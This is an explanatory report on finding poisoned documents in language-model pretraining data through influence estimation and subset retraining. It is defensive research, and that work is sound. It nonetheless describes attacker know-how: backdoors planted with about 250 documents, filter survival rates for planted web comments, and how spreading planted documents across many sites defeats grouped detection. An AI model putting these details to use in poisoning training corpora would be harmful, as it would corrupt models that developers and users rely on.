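# Finding poisoned documents in pretraining data by influence estimation

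## Planted documents and what a detector has to find

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. To poison a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, an attacker writes documents and puts them where developers are likely to collect them, hoping that the model will learn some behaviour from them. Most of the training text for such a model comes from the public web, and there is far too much of it for people to read. A developer who suspects an attack, or wants to rule one out, may have to find a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions.

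Influence estimation is one way to search for planted documents. A document's influence is how much a chosen measure of the model's behaviour would change if the developers left that document out of training. They can measure it by retraining the model without the document, or approximate it from gradients, which training computes to decide how to adjust the model. Documents that cause a behaviour should have a high influence on it, so ranking the corpus by influence should put the planted documents near the top. How well this works depends on what and how much the attacker planted, and on how much the developers already know about the attack.

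### How web text becomes training data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. In this stage, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) using a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token given the text before it. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of questions and answers to teach it to follow requests and refuse harmful ones.

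To collect web text for the corpus, developers crawl pages themselves or, in many cases, start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Software then extracts the main text from each page's code. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), pipelines usually go on to identify the language, use rules to discard low-quality text, and remove near-duplicates. Some also use a classifier to score each page for quality. All these steps assess a document's form, and none of the four public pipelines tested in the paper checks whether a statement is true or a piece of code works, so an attacker's page that looks ordinary has a fair chance of being kept.

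### Backdoors and triggers

In most of the research, the planted behaviour is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition called the trigger. The simplest trigger is a string of characters in the prompt, but a style of writing or the mention of an event after the model's release can also be a trigger. A backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing because a tester who does not know the trigger will almost never type it.

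Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed also needs normal behaviour on other prompts. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts that contain a string similar to the trigger.

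Planted documents can also work without a trigger. For example, an attacker may want the model to prefer one company's products to another's, in which case every user who asks about such products is a target.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker needs as a share of the corpus. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues showed that controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for several kinds of backdoor. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, a lot of text to insert unnoticed, and larger models train on still more data. If the amount needed grew in proportion to the corpus, the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

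Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to use compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight set-ups, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the corpus at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

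The planted documents were meant to teach the model a crude backdoor that would make it produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because it can be observed in a model straight out of pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers becomes visible only once the model has learned to refuse them, so each test would need a further round of training.

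To test for the backdoor, they had each model continue the openings of unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is high when tokens are unpredictable. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The headline result is based on this threshold rather than an attack success rate.

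The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but it failed with 100. The documents average 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. At the standard ratio of training tokens to parameters, that is 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack was not visibly weaker. The backdoor also took hold at about the same point in training for all sizes, most clearly with 500 documents, where the ranges of all the runs overlapped.

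A second set of experiments separated count from percentage more directly. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with published intermediate states, and resumed training its 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, and this time they reported attack success rates. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with very different shares reached similar success rates after training on the same number of planted samples, regardless of how much clean text came in between. However, the model needed more planted samples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of samples used for a single parameter update. The researchers suspect that the number of separate updates also matters, but they expect this to matter little in a real attack, where planted documents would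 be thinly spread.

The timing of the poisoning also made little difference. The researchers took versions of Pythia from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches, and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned examples at the same learning rate. All three showed a strong backdoor after four of these batches. Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 planted examples in each case to bring the language switch above an 80% success rate. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the data set. That is almost no growth, though the researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same points.

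The evidence covers a small part of what matters in practice. The behaviours tested, gibberish and a change of language, are easy to learn and measure. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a subtler behaviour, such as an AI agent that takes harmful actions in certain contexts, would take more documents. Their largest corpus is also small by current standards. Dolma, an open corpus from 2024, holds three trillion tokens, more than eleven times as many, so the number of documents needed would have to stay constant well beyond the range they measured. They tested no number between 100 and 250, so the threshold could be anywhere in that interval. Further clean training also weakened the language-switch backdoor. A document count may not be the right unit for every poison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, defines its poison as a probability per token and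 tracks the damage to the model's perplexity on clean text.

The result is still bad for detection. If k, the number of planted documents, can stay at a few hundred while N, the number of documents in the corpus, grows with each new generation of models, then the planted documents become a smaller share of the corpus and harder to find.

### How likely planted text is to reach the corpus

In those experiments the researchers put the poison straight into the training data, but an outsider has to get it past the crawler and the filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds that text in the comment sections of other people's websites would get through. They took archived pages from Common Crawl, so they posted nothing on live sites, and replaced existing comments with their own short questions and answers,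 about 37 words on average. They then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps of Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the OLMo 3 models.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rules on length, symbols, repetition and the like | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
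| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

Together, the three filters let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. At an end-to-end rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could reach that many. Most of the losses are unrelated to the poison. Nearly 97% of pages have no comments, and pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

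The estimate probably overstates the attacker's access because it treats every page with comments as open to the attacker. In a separate count by the same researchers, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. If only those pages counted, the rate would drop to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000. A different pipeline would also change the figures. Some routes fail entirely. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

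The kind of text the attacker plants also matters. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, the gibberish attack survived in 1.2% of documents, while a claim that one product is better than another survived in 65.3%. For a third type, harmful answers tied to a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents and the trigger in under 7%. The two studies should therefore be combined with care, because the figure of 250 comes from long documents full of random tokens, and the figure of 0.13% from a few dozen words of fluent prose on somebody else's page. Nobody has yet carried a backdoor from a comment section through to a trained model.

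They did show that text in the style of their comments can change a model's preferences once it is in the corpus. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with planted claims favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then checked which one the model favoured in new sentences. With 0.001% of tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's side 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. Fine-tuning afterwards removed most of the gap.

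These runs set the poison by percentage, but the amounts calculated from those percentages agree loosely with the result on counts. The 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01% had about 260,000 planted tokens and moved by 9.5 percentage points. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% had about 284,000 and moved by 11.1. Other pairs match less well, and the researchers did not design the experiment to settle the question.

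### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a public poisoning campaign that appeared around the turn of 2026, asks website operators to pass text and code with deliberate errors to AI crawlers. Its organisers want to damage the models that train on this material. Futurism quotes a statement from the project's website that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species", and SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* links the idea to research on how practical poisoning attacks are. According to Red Hot Cyber, which relays a report by The Register, five people take part and some work for large American AI companies. The claim about their employers comes from The Register's source and has not been independently confirmed.

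Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, and 98% of them were unique. Three annotators then read a sample of 322 documents and found at least one defect in 219 of them (68%). The defects were calls to software functions that do not exist, misuse of functions that do, false statements of fact, and broken logic. Broken logic was the most common defect in both code and prose.

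The same four kinds of defect recur across the sample, but the documents hardly repeat, because the service generates a new one for each request. Common Crawl captured its output 14 times between January and June 2026 and stored 14 different documents. A developer who has found one Poison Fountain document therefore cannot use one of the simplest defences, which is to fingerprint its content and search for copies. Zhang and colleagues had to rely on the crawl's records to show that the text was there. The generator also changes, and its developer announced 11 new versions between February and June.

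The filters remove little of Poison Fountain's code. In a reconstruction of the pipeline behind StarCoder2, a family of programming models, 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source files from GitHub. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the prose passed, depending on the pipeline. No one has shown that any of this text harms a model, and Zhang and colleagues did not train one. They found no Poison Fountain text in a released corpus, but they did find one page from Nepenthes, a different tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. The page was among the more than 443 million documents in the parts of FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus, that they searched.

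Poison Fountain differs from the gibberish backdoor as a target for influence estimation. All 250 backdoor documents train the model to produce the same output, so a developer who has seen that output can look for the documents responsible for it. Poison Fountain's documents contain mistakes about unrelated things. If each mistake occurs only once, there may be no common behaviour to trace, and the effect of any single document may be too small and too specific for anyone to notice.

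### The detection task

An attacker has planted k of the N documents in a corpus. A detector scores every document and lists the highest-scoring ones for a person to review. Recall is the share of planted documents that are on the list, and precision is the share of listed documents that were planted.

Precision is the harder of the two to achieve, simply because planted documents are so rare. Suppose that a document has 1,000 tokens on average. A corpus of 260 billion tokens then has 260 million documents, and 250 planted ones make up about one in a million. A detector that catches all of them and wrongly flags only one clean document in a thousand produces a list of about 260,000, with a precision below 0.1%. In general, if r is the recall and f the share of clean documents that the detector flags by mistake,

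precision = rk / (rk + f(N − k)).

For half of the list to be planted documents, f must fall to about rk/N, which in this example means at most one false alarm per million clean documents. A less precise list could still be useful. If a list of 1,000 documents included 200 of the 250 planted ones, its recall would be 80% and its precision 20%, and a small team could read it.

How much recall a developer needs depends on the purpose. A handful of planted documents may be enough to establish that an attack took place, and if they share a trigger string, a plain text search will turn up the others. Preventing the backdoor by retraining without the suspected documents depends on how many planted documents remain in the corpus. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. On that evidence, a detector would have to find 150 of 250 planted documents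 (60% recall) or 400 of 500 (80% recall), so an attacker can raise the required recall by planting more documents than necessary. These thresholds apply to one crude backdoor, and a different attack could succeed with fewer documents left.

### Three starting points

To score documents by their influence, a developer has to specify a query, which is the output or behaviour whose causes they want to find in the training data. How good the query can be depends on what the developer has already seen.

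The most favourable case is when the developer already knows the bad output. For example, a user reports that the model writes nonsense after a certain string, and the developer reproduces it. The query is then that output together with the prompt that led to it. Even in this case, redundant documents make the search harder. If an attacker planted 500 documents where 250 would be enough, the model would keep its backdoor without any one of them, and even without half. Each document, measured alone, would therefore have almost no influence. This effect is called masking, and a search has to allow for it.

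In other cases the developer suspects only a kind of behaviour, for example that some unknown phrase makes the model comply with harmful requests. The developer can write a query that represents that behaviour, such as a set of harmful answers, but can't include the trigger. Guessing the trigger is unlikely to help. In the Pythia experiments, the poisoned models behaved normally on prompts without the trigger. Similar strings did set off the backdoor somewhat more often right after heavy poisoning, but further clean training soon brought near-trigger accuracy, the share of such strings that don't set it off, back close to 100%. A bias without a trigger is easier to work with, since a query about Boeing and Airbus will show a planted preference between them.

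The last possibility is that nobody has seen anything suspicious, and the developer wants to know whether the corpus is clean. Without a query, the developer can only look for documents, or groups of documents, whose effect on training is unusual in some general sense. A web corpus contains plenty of harmless text that would also stand out, such as server logs, tables of figures and pages in rare languages. Most developers would be in this position with Poison Fountain, because its documents have no trigger and its code is almost impossible to tell from ordinary code using the filters.

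## Retraining without the suspect documents

When a developer has a query, the most direct way to learn whether a document contributed to the behaviour is to train the model again without it and see what changes. This method, called counterfactual retraining, takes far too much compute to repeat for every document in a web corpus. It still matters because the methods that need less compute are meant to estimate its result, and because its results explain why a search for planted documents can't treat them one at a time.

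### Leave-one-out influence

Let D be the pretraining corpus and m(D) a measure of the behaviour in a model trained on D, for example the share of triggered prompts that produce gibberish. The leave-one-out influence of a document z is

influence(z) = m(D) − m(D without z).

A positive value means that the document strengthens the behaviour. Two models trained on the same corpus differ slightly because the initial parameters and the order of the documents are random. A careful measurement therefore requires training several models with z and several without it, then comparing the averages. Doing this for every document in a corpus of 260 million would take at least 260 million extra training runs.

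The retraining definition of influence doesn't depend on how the model works inside. Unlike gradient approximations, it doesn't assume that training reached an optimum or that removing a document shifts the parameters only slightly. Researchers therefore use retraining as the reference for other methods. They estimate the documents' influence, retrain the model without some of the documents, and check whether its behaviour changed as predicted.

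An average over new training runs shows what a training procedure tends to produce from a corpus, but the developer often has one particular faulty model to explain. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) therefore treats retraining as an important target for data attribution (tracing behaviour back to training data), but not as the only ground truth for explaining a single trained model. This distinction should matter less for planted documents, because an attacker wants the backdoor to appear in whatever model the developer trains.

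### Masking

Leave-one-out retraining fails when redundant planted documents hide one another's influence, an effect called masking. If an attacker has planted 250 documents and 150 would be enough, the developer could remove any 100 of them and see no change. The backdoor disappears only when 101 are gone, and there are far too many groups of 101 documents to try. More precise measurement doesn't help, because each document's leave-one-out influence is zero.

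Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, showed the effect in an image classifier. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and poisoned 50 of them with a red square as the trigger. They trained models on random subsets of different sizes and recorded how confidently each model gave the attacker's label to a test picture with the trigger. Randomly dropping up to half of the training pictures did not change this confidence, which fell only at some subset size between 10% and 50% of the full set.

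### Training on random subsets

That experiment also suggests a remedy. When a subset contains only just enough planted documents to produce the behaviour, removing any one of them affects the result. A developer can train many models, each on a random part of the corpus, and record which documents each model was trained on and how strongly it showed the behaviour. Planted documents will appear more often in the subsets whose models show it.

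Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed this into a general method. A datamodel is a function that predicts, from nothing but the list of included training examples, how a model trained on them will behave on one chosen input. In its linear form the prediction is

predicted behaviour = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θ_N x_N,

where x_i is 1 if the subset includes example i and 0 if it doesn't. The weight θ_i is an estimate of what example i contributes. Ilyas and colleagues fitted the weights by lasso regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which suits a problem where only a few examples matter.

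They trained 300,000 small classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, each taking 17 seconds on one graphics processor. To test whether the weights were useful outside random subsets, they removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 pictures, retrained, and compared the effect on the target picture with the sum of the removed pictures' weights. The correlation was 0.96, so for these classifiers a plain sum predicted the effect of removing a group very well. For a fifth of the test pictures, removing about 40 training pictures with the largest weights was enough to make the classifier get the test picture wrong. Other rankings, including one by gradient-based influence, required removing more than 600 to get the same result.

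Subset size affects which causes datamodels identify. For some test pictures, datamodels built from 10% subsets gave their largest weights to near-duplicates that the 50% datamodels missed, while for others the larger subsets worked better. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that small subsets reveal effects that depend on larger groups of examples. This is consistent with masking, since a random half of the data usually contains enough of a large group to produce the group's effect.

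A developer doesn't know the right size beforehand, so Lin and colleagues vary it. Their measure, the average marginal effect of an example z, is

AME(z) = E[m(S with z) − m(S)],

where S is a random subset without z and E stands for the average over many such subsets. To draw S, they pick a keep probability from a list, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then keep each of the other examples with that probability. If the keep probability can instead take any value between 0 and 1 with equal chance, the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team.

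A lasso regression can estimate the separate effects of all N examples from a shared set of training runs, since measuring them one at a time would be impractical. Each run includes some examples and leaves out others, so it provides information about all of them. If only k of the N examples have any effect, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log N instead of N. The training subsets don't depend on the query, so the same trained models can be reused for other queries.

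The lasso alone also selects some innocent examples. To limit this, Lin and colleagues give each example a decoy, or knockoff, which is a random variable drawn in the same way as the example's inclusion but not used in training. Any weight the lasso gives a decoy must be noise, so comparing the real examples' weights with the decoys' weights gives a cut-off that keeps false alarms rare.

### The test on CIFAR-10

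In their hardest test, Lin and colleagues hid 20 poisoned pictures among 49,970. They first tried influence functions, the best-known gradient approximation of leave-one-out influence. Only 2 of the 20 ranked in the top 190, a recall of 10% and a precision of about 1%.

The approximation might have been inaccurate, so they also measured leave-one-out influence directly by training 39 models, each without one picture. The omitted pictures were the ten with the highest influence scores, the ten with the lowest, and all the remaining poisoned pictures. Many poisoned pictures had almost as little effect as clean ones, so even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out influence would have missed them. Because they trained only one model per omitted picture, random differences between training runs may also have hidden some small effects, and the test can't distinguish this from masking.

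The subset method did much better. With about 2,500 models trained from scratch, it flagged 58.8% of the poisoned pictures on average, and 95.3% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned. The table lists this result with others from the same paper. In some tests, Lin and colleagues kept or dropped whole sources of data, such as everything from one writer or one web address. The numbers of models are calculated from the settings they report.

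| Data | Poisoned | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 of 49,970 pictures | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 of 50,000 pictures | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 of 3,578 writers | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 5 of 5,025 web sources | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon book reviews | 11 of 1,000 groups of reviewers | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

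The method can also distinguish between attacks. When Lin and colleagues planted three different triggers in CIFAR-10, with 20 pictures each, a query about one trigger identified that trigger's pictures with 96% to 97% precision and 66% to 90% recall. An outlier-detection method put nearly all the poisoned pictures into one group, along with many clean ones.

Varying the keep probability was important. When it was fixed at 0.5, recall in the test with 50 poisoned pictures was only 3.2%, though with half as many models. The regression also mattered. In the same test, with recall at 61% for both methods, the regression without decoys had a precision of 88%, while a simple comparison of averages with and without each picture had 29%.

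These 2022 experiments used image classifiers, except for those on book reviews, which used a small text classifier. One of the CIFAR-10 models takes less than two minutes to train. The poison was also much more common than it would be in a web corpus. Twenty pictures in 49,970 is 400 per million, while 250 documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens is about one per million documents.

### Later tests on language models

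In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) retrained language models of 50 million parameters on subsets of a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text. They wanted to test how well scores computed in advance could predict which subsets would give better results on sets of test questions, and were not looking for poison. They measured this with the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects over many random subsets, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guesswork.

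Adding up the scores of the documents in a subset gave a correlation of 0.086. Correcting for overlap, so that similar documents count for less when there are many of them, raised it to 0.360, which is still a weak guide to what retraining would show. The document scores came from the internal values of a trained model, not from a regression on retrained subsets, so the result doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.96 for image datamodels. But it suggests that redundancy is a serious problem in ordinary web text as well.

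*DATE-LM* (2025) comes closer to poisoning. The researchers trained language models on text with false facts, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". They ranked the training examples with attribution methods, removed the top ten for each entity together, and retrained. The new models gave the false answers less often than models retrained after a similar removal based on simpler rankings. This supports removing suspects as a group, but neither study shows that regression on random subsets would find a backdoor in a pretraining corpus.

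### What a search would cost

Suppose that an attacker has planted 250 documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens, and that a model acquires the backdoor if and only if it trains on at least 150 of them. The figure of 150 is an assumption, because the experiments of Souly and colleagues show only that the threshold is between 100 and 250. Suppose also that the developer knows how to set off the backdoor and can test each model for it, but that the planted documents share no string that a text search could find.

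In each run the developer keeps every document with probability 0.6. On average 150 planted documents remain, and about half of the models have the backdoor. A particular planted document decides the outcome only if exactly 149 of the other 249 are in the subset. The probability of that is

C(249, 149) × 0.6¹⁴⁹ × 0.4¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0515,

where C(249, 149) is the number of ways to choose 149 documents out of 249. Including the document therefore raises the chance of a backdoor by about 5 percentage points, whereas leaving it out of the full corpus would have changed nothing.

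The developer has to see those 5 points through the noise. In M runs, a document is present in about 0.6M and absent from 0.4M. The difference in backdoor rate between the two sets has a standard error of

√(0.25/0.6M + 0.25/0.4M) ≈ 1.02/√M.

At M = 16,000 the standard error is 0.8 points, so a planted document should score about 6.4 standard errors. The developer is comparing 260 million documents (at 1,000 tokens each), and the highest-scoring clean one will reach about 5.8 by chance. Roughly 70% of the planted documents should rank above it. Corpus size makes little difference by itself. With 365 million shorter documents, the highest-scoring clean one would reach 5.9, and 16,000 runs would still be enough.

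Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. Suppose the developer uses a proxy model with 600 million parameters, trained on 60% of the corpus, or 156 billion tokens. One run then takes 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, and 16,000 runs take 9.0 × 10²⁴. Training a 13-billion-parameter model once on the whole corpus takes 2.0 × 10²², so the search takes as much computation as about 440 such trainings. If the search used 13-billion-parameter models instead of the proxy, it would take as much computation as 9,600 such trainings.

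The figure of 16,000 runs could be too high or too low. It comes from a simple comparison of averages. A regression can also account for the other planted documents, which cause most of the variation between runs, and if it did so perfectly, about 5,800 runs would be enough. But Lin and colleagues used between 8 and 48 times k log₂N runs in their experiments, which here would mean 56,000 to 335,000.

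The example also assumes a lucky choice of keep probability. At 0.5, only about one model in a thousand would have the backdoor, and a single document would change that probability by 0.04 percentage points. The developer would need around 60 times as many runs. A developer who doesn't know k or the threshold has to spread the runs over several keep probabilities, and many of those runs will provide little information.

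### Making the search cheaper

Testing groups of documents can reduce the compute needed far more than any other change. Suppose the corpus comes from a million websites, and the attacker put all 250 poisoned documents on five of them, 50 on each. The developer now keeps each site as a whole with probability 0.6 and otherwise drops it. The backdoor appears if at least three of the five sites remain, so any one of them determines the outcome when exactly two of the other four remain. This happens 35% of the time, so one site has about seven times the effect that one document had. About 220 runs then give the same reliability as before, using as much compute as six full trainings. If the five sites are of average size, they contain about 1,300 pages, few enough for people to read.

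Training data can also be grouped by time. Lin and colleagues divided 307,159 Amazon reviewers into 308 groups by the date of their first review. Fifteen reviewers, all in two of these groups, had contributed poisoned reviews. The researchers used a single set of 1,588 models to identify suspicious groups and then suspicious reviewers within them. They found 60% of the 15 with almost no false alarms. When they tested all the reviewers separately with the same number of models, they found none. Web text could similarly be grouped by crawl date.

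Grouping stops working when the attacker spreads the documents out. If each of the 250 is on a different site, dropping a site removes only one planted document, and the effect is again 5 points. Having a million candidates instead of 260 million only reduces the number of runs to about 11,300. The comment-section attack studied by Graf and colleagues would produce this kind of spread because the attacker writes on other people's pages, and so would Poison Fountain because it depends on many separate website operators. Grouping by crawl date might still expose comments posted in one burst, but not a campaign that runs slowly over months. Dropping a large group, such as a big site or a month of crawling, also removes a lot of clean text, which may itself change the measured behaviour.

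A continuous measure also helps, since recording only success or failure loses information. In the example, a model that saw 140 planted documents counts as a failure, even if the trigger already makes its text slightly less coherent. The rise in perplexity that Souly and colleagues measured could detect this. Ilyas and colleagues recorded the margin between the score of the correct class and that of the strongest wrong class, not just whether the classifier was right. If the measure rose in proportion to the number of planted documents, the example would need about 10,200 runs instead of 16,000. More usefully, the measure would still respond when the keep probability is badly chosen. If the behaviour switches on all at once, there is nothing to measure below the threshold and the advantage disappears.

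Using the small proxy already cuts the compute by a factor of about 22. The justification is that, in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the attack worked with the same number of poisoned documents at 600 million and at 13 billion parameters. But their 600-million-parameter models were trained on at most about 24 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what the proxy would be trained on here. A small proxy is also no use for a behaviour that only larger models are capable of. If the behaviour appears only after the model has been trained to refuse harmful requests, each of the thousands of runs also needs fine-tuning.

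As a further shortcut, Lin and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the finished model on each subset instead of training from scratch. For CIFAR-10, this reduced the time per model from 108.5 seconds to 7.9. The finished model has already learned the backdoor, so the shortcut works only if fine-tuning on a subset with few planted examples removes it. In the test with 20 poisoned pictures, recall dropped from 58.8% to 0.8% with the same number of models, and recovered to 64.8% only with six times as many. Fine-tuning may remove a backdoor slowly in a language model. The language-switch backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia weakened gradually over more than a thousand further batches of clean text.

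## Estimating influence from gradients

Gradient approximation uses a single training run to estimate how retraining without a document would change the model. The model's loss on a document is the average negative log-probability of the document's tokens, so it is low for text that the model predicts well. A developer can compute the gradient of this loss, which lists how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. If a planted document and a bad output have similar gradients, training on the document tends to make the output more likely. Turning this idea into an estimate of influence takes calculus whose assumptions matter a good deal for planted documents.

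### Deriving the influence function

The influence function comes from robust statistics, where researchers use it to study how strongly single observations affect a result. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to neural networks. In what follows, θ stands for the model's parameters (no longer for the weights of a datamodel), L(z, θ) for the loss on a document z, and R(θ) for the average loss over the N documents of the corpus:

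R(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)].

Assume for now that training has found θ̂, the parameters with the lowest average loss. Removing a document is an abrupt change, and calculus deals with gradual ones. The derivation therefore begins by giving z a small extra weight ε. The new optimum, θ̂(ε), minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0 this is the original training problem. At ε = −1/N the extra term cancels z's term in the average, which removes the document from the objective. The method computes how fast the optimum moves as ε changes near zero, then extrapolates to ε = −1/N.

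At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, this means

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Let Δ be the shift θ̂(ε) − θ̂. If the shift is small, ∇R(θ̂(ε)) is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, which describes how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. Since θ̂ is a minimum, ∇R(θ̂) is zero. Dropping the terms that contain ε multiplied by Δ leaves

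HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The document's gradient gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ accounts for the effect of the rest of the corpus. The parameters move far in directions where the average loss is flat, but only a little where it curves steeply, because a small shift there is enough for the other documents' gradients to balance the push.

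The last step goes from parameters to behaviour. If m(θ) measures the behaviour, the chain rule says that it changes by about ∇m(θ̂) · Δ, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Setting ε = −1/N gives the change caused by removal. Influence is the measure with the document minus the measure without it, so the sign turns round:

influence(z) ≈ −(1/N) ∇m(θ̂) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

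The measure has to change smoothly with the parameters. The share of triggered prompts that produce gibberish doesn't, so developers usually take the log-probability of one observed bad output q, which is −L(q, θ). The minus signs then cancel:

influence(z) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(q, θ̂) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

When only a grader can recognise the behaviour, the developer can sample several answers from the model, grade them, and use the gradient that reinforcement learning would compute from the grades. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that includes this option.

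In this form, a positive score means that the document made the output more likely, but papers differ on the sign. Koh and Liang's formula gives the effect of upweighting a document on the query's loss, so a document that supports the output gets a negative score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score predicts that removing the document will lower the model's confidence. A developer who sorts the list the wrong way will read the documents that most reduced the probability of the bad output.

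### A worked example: the mean of ten numbers

The smallest useful example has one parameter. Let the training data be ten numbers and the loss (θ − z)², so that the best parameter is the mean. Nine of the numbers are 0, and an attacker has planted a 10. The mean is 1. At the planted number the gradient is 2 × (1 − 10) = −18, and the second derivative is 2 everywhere. If the measure is the mean itself, the predicted shift after removal is

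(1/10) × (1/2) × (−18) = −0.9.

The true shift is −1, because the mean of nine zeros is 0. The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature from all ten numbers, although only nine remain after the removal.

Now suppose that the attacker has planted two 10s among eight zeros. The mean is 2, and the predicted shift from removing each planted number is (1/10) × (1/2) × 2 × (2 − 10) = −0.8. The two estimates add up to −1.6, but removing both numbers shifts the mean by −2. Each estimate is also smaller in size than the 0.9 for a single planted 10, although the attack is now twice as strong. In this mild form of masking, each 10 pulls the mean towards the other, which makes both gradients smaller.

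With k planted numbers out of N, the sum of the estimates captures a fraction 1 − k/N of the true effect. This formula is misleading for a language model, which has very many parameters. It implies a negligible error for 250 documents among 260 million, but if a trigger occurs nowhere else in the corpus, the planted documents may be almost the only ones that constrain the parameters in some directions. The error then depends on their share of the curvature in those directions, not their share of the corpus. Under squared loss, if they supply 80% of that curvature, the summed estimates capture only 20% of the effect of removing them all.

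Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, argue that first-order estimates can be inaccurate for groups because removing a group can move the parameters too far. They added second-order terms, which brought the estimates for linear models closer to the true effects of removing groups of various sizes and types. However, a second-order score applies to a whole group, so a developer can no longer score documents one by one and add up the results.

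### Rescaled influence functions

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) still scores examples one by one, but corrects each score by using the Hessian of the remaining data instead of all the data. In logistic regression and similar models, this amounts to multiplying the ordinary estimate by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature along the example's gradient that comes from the example itself.

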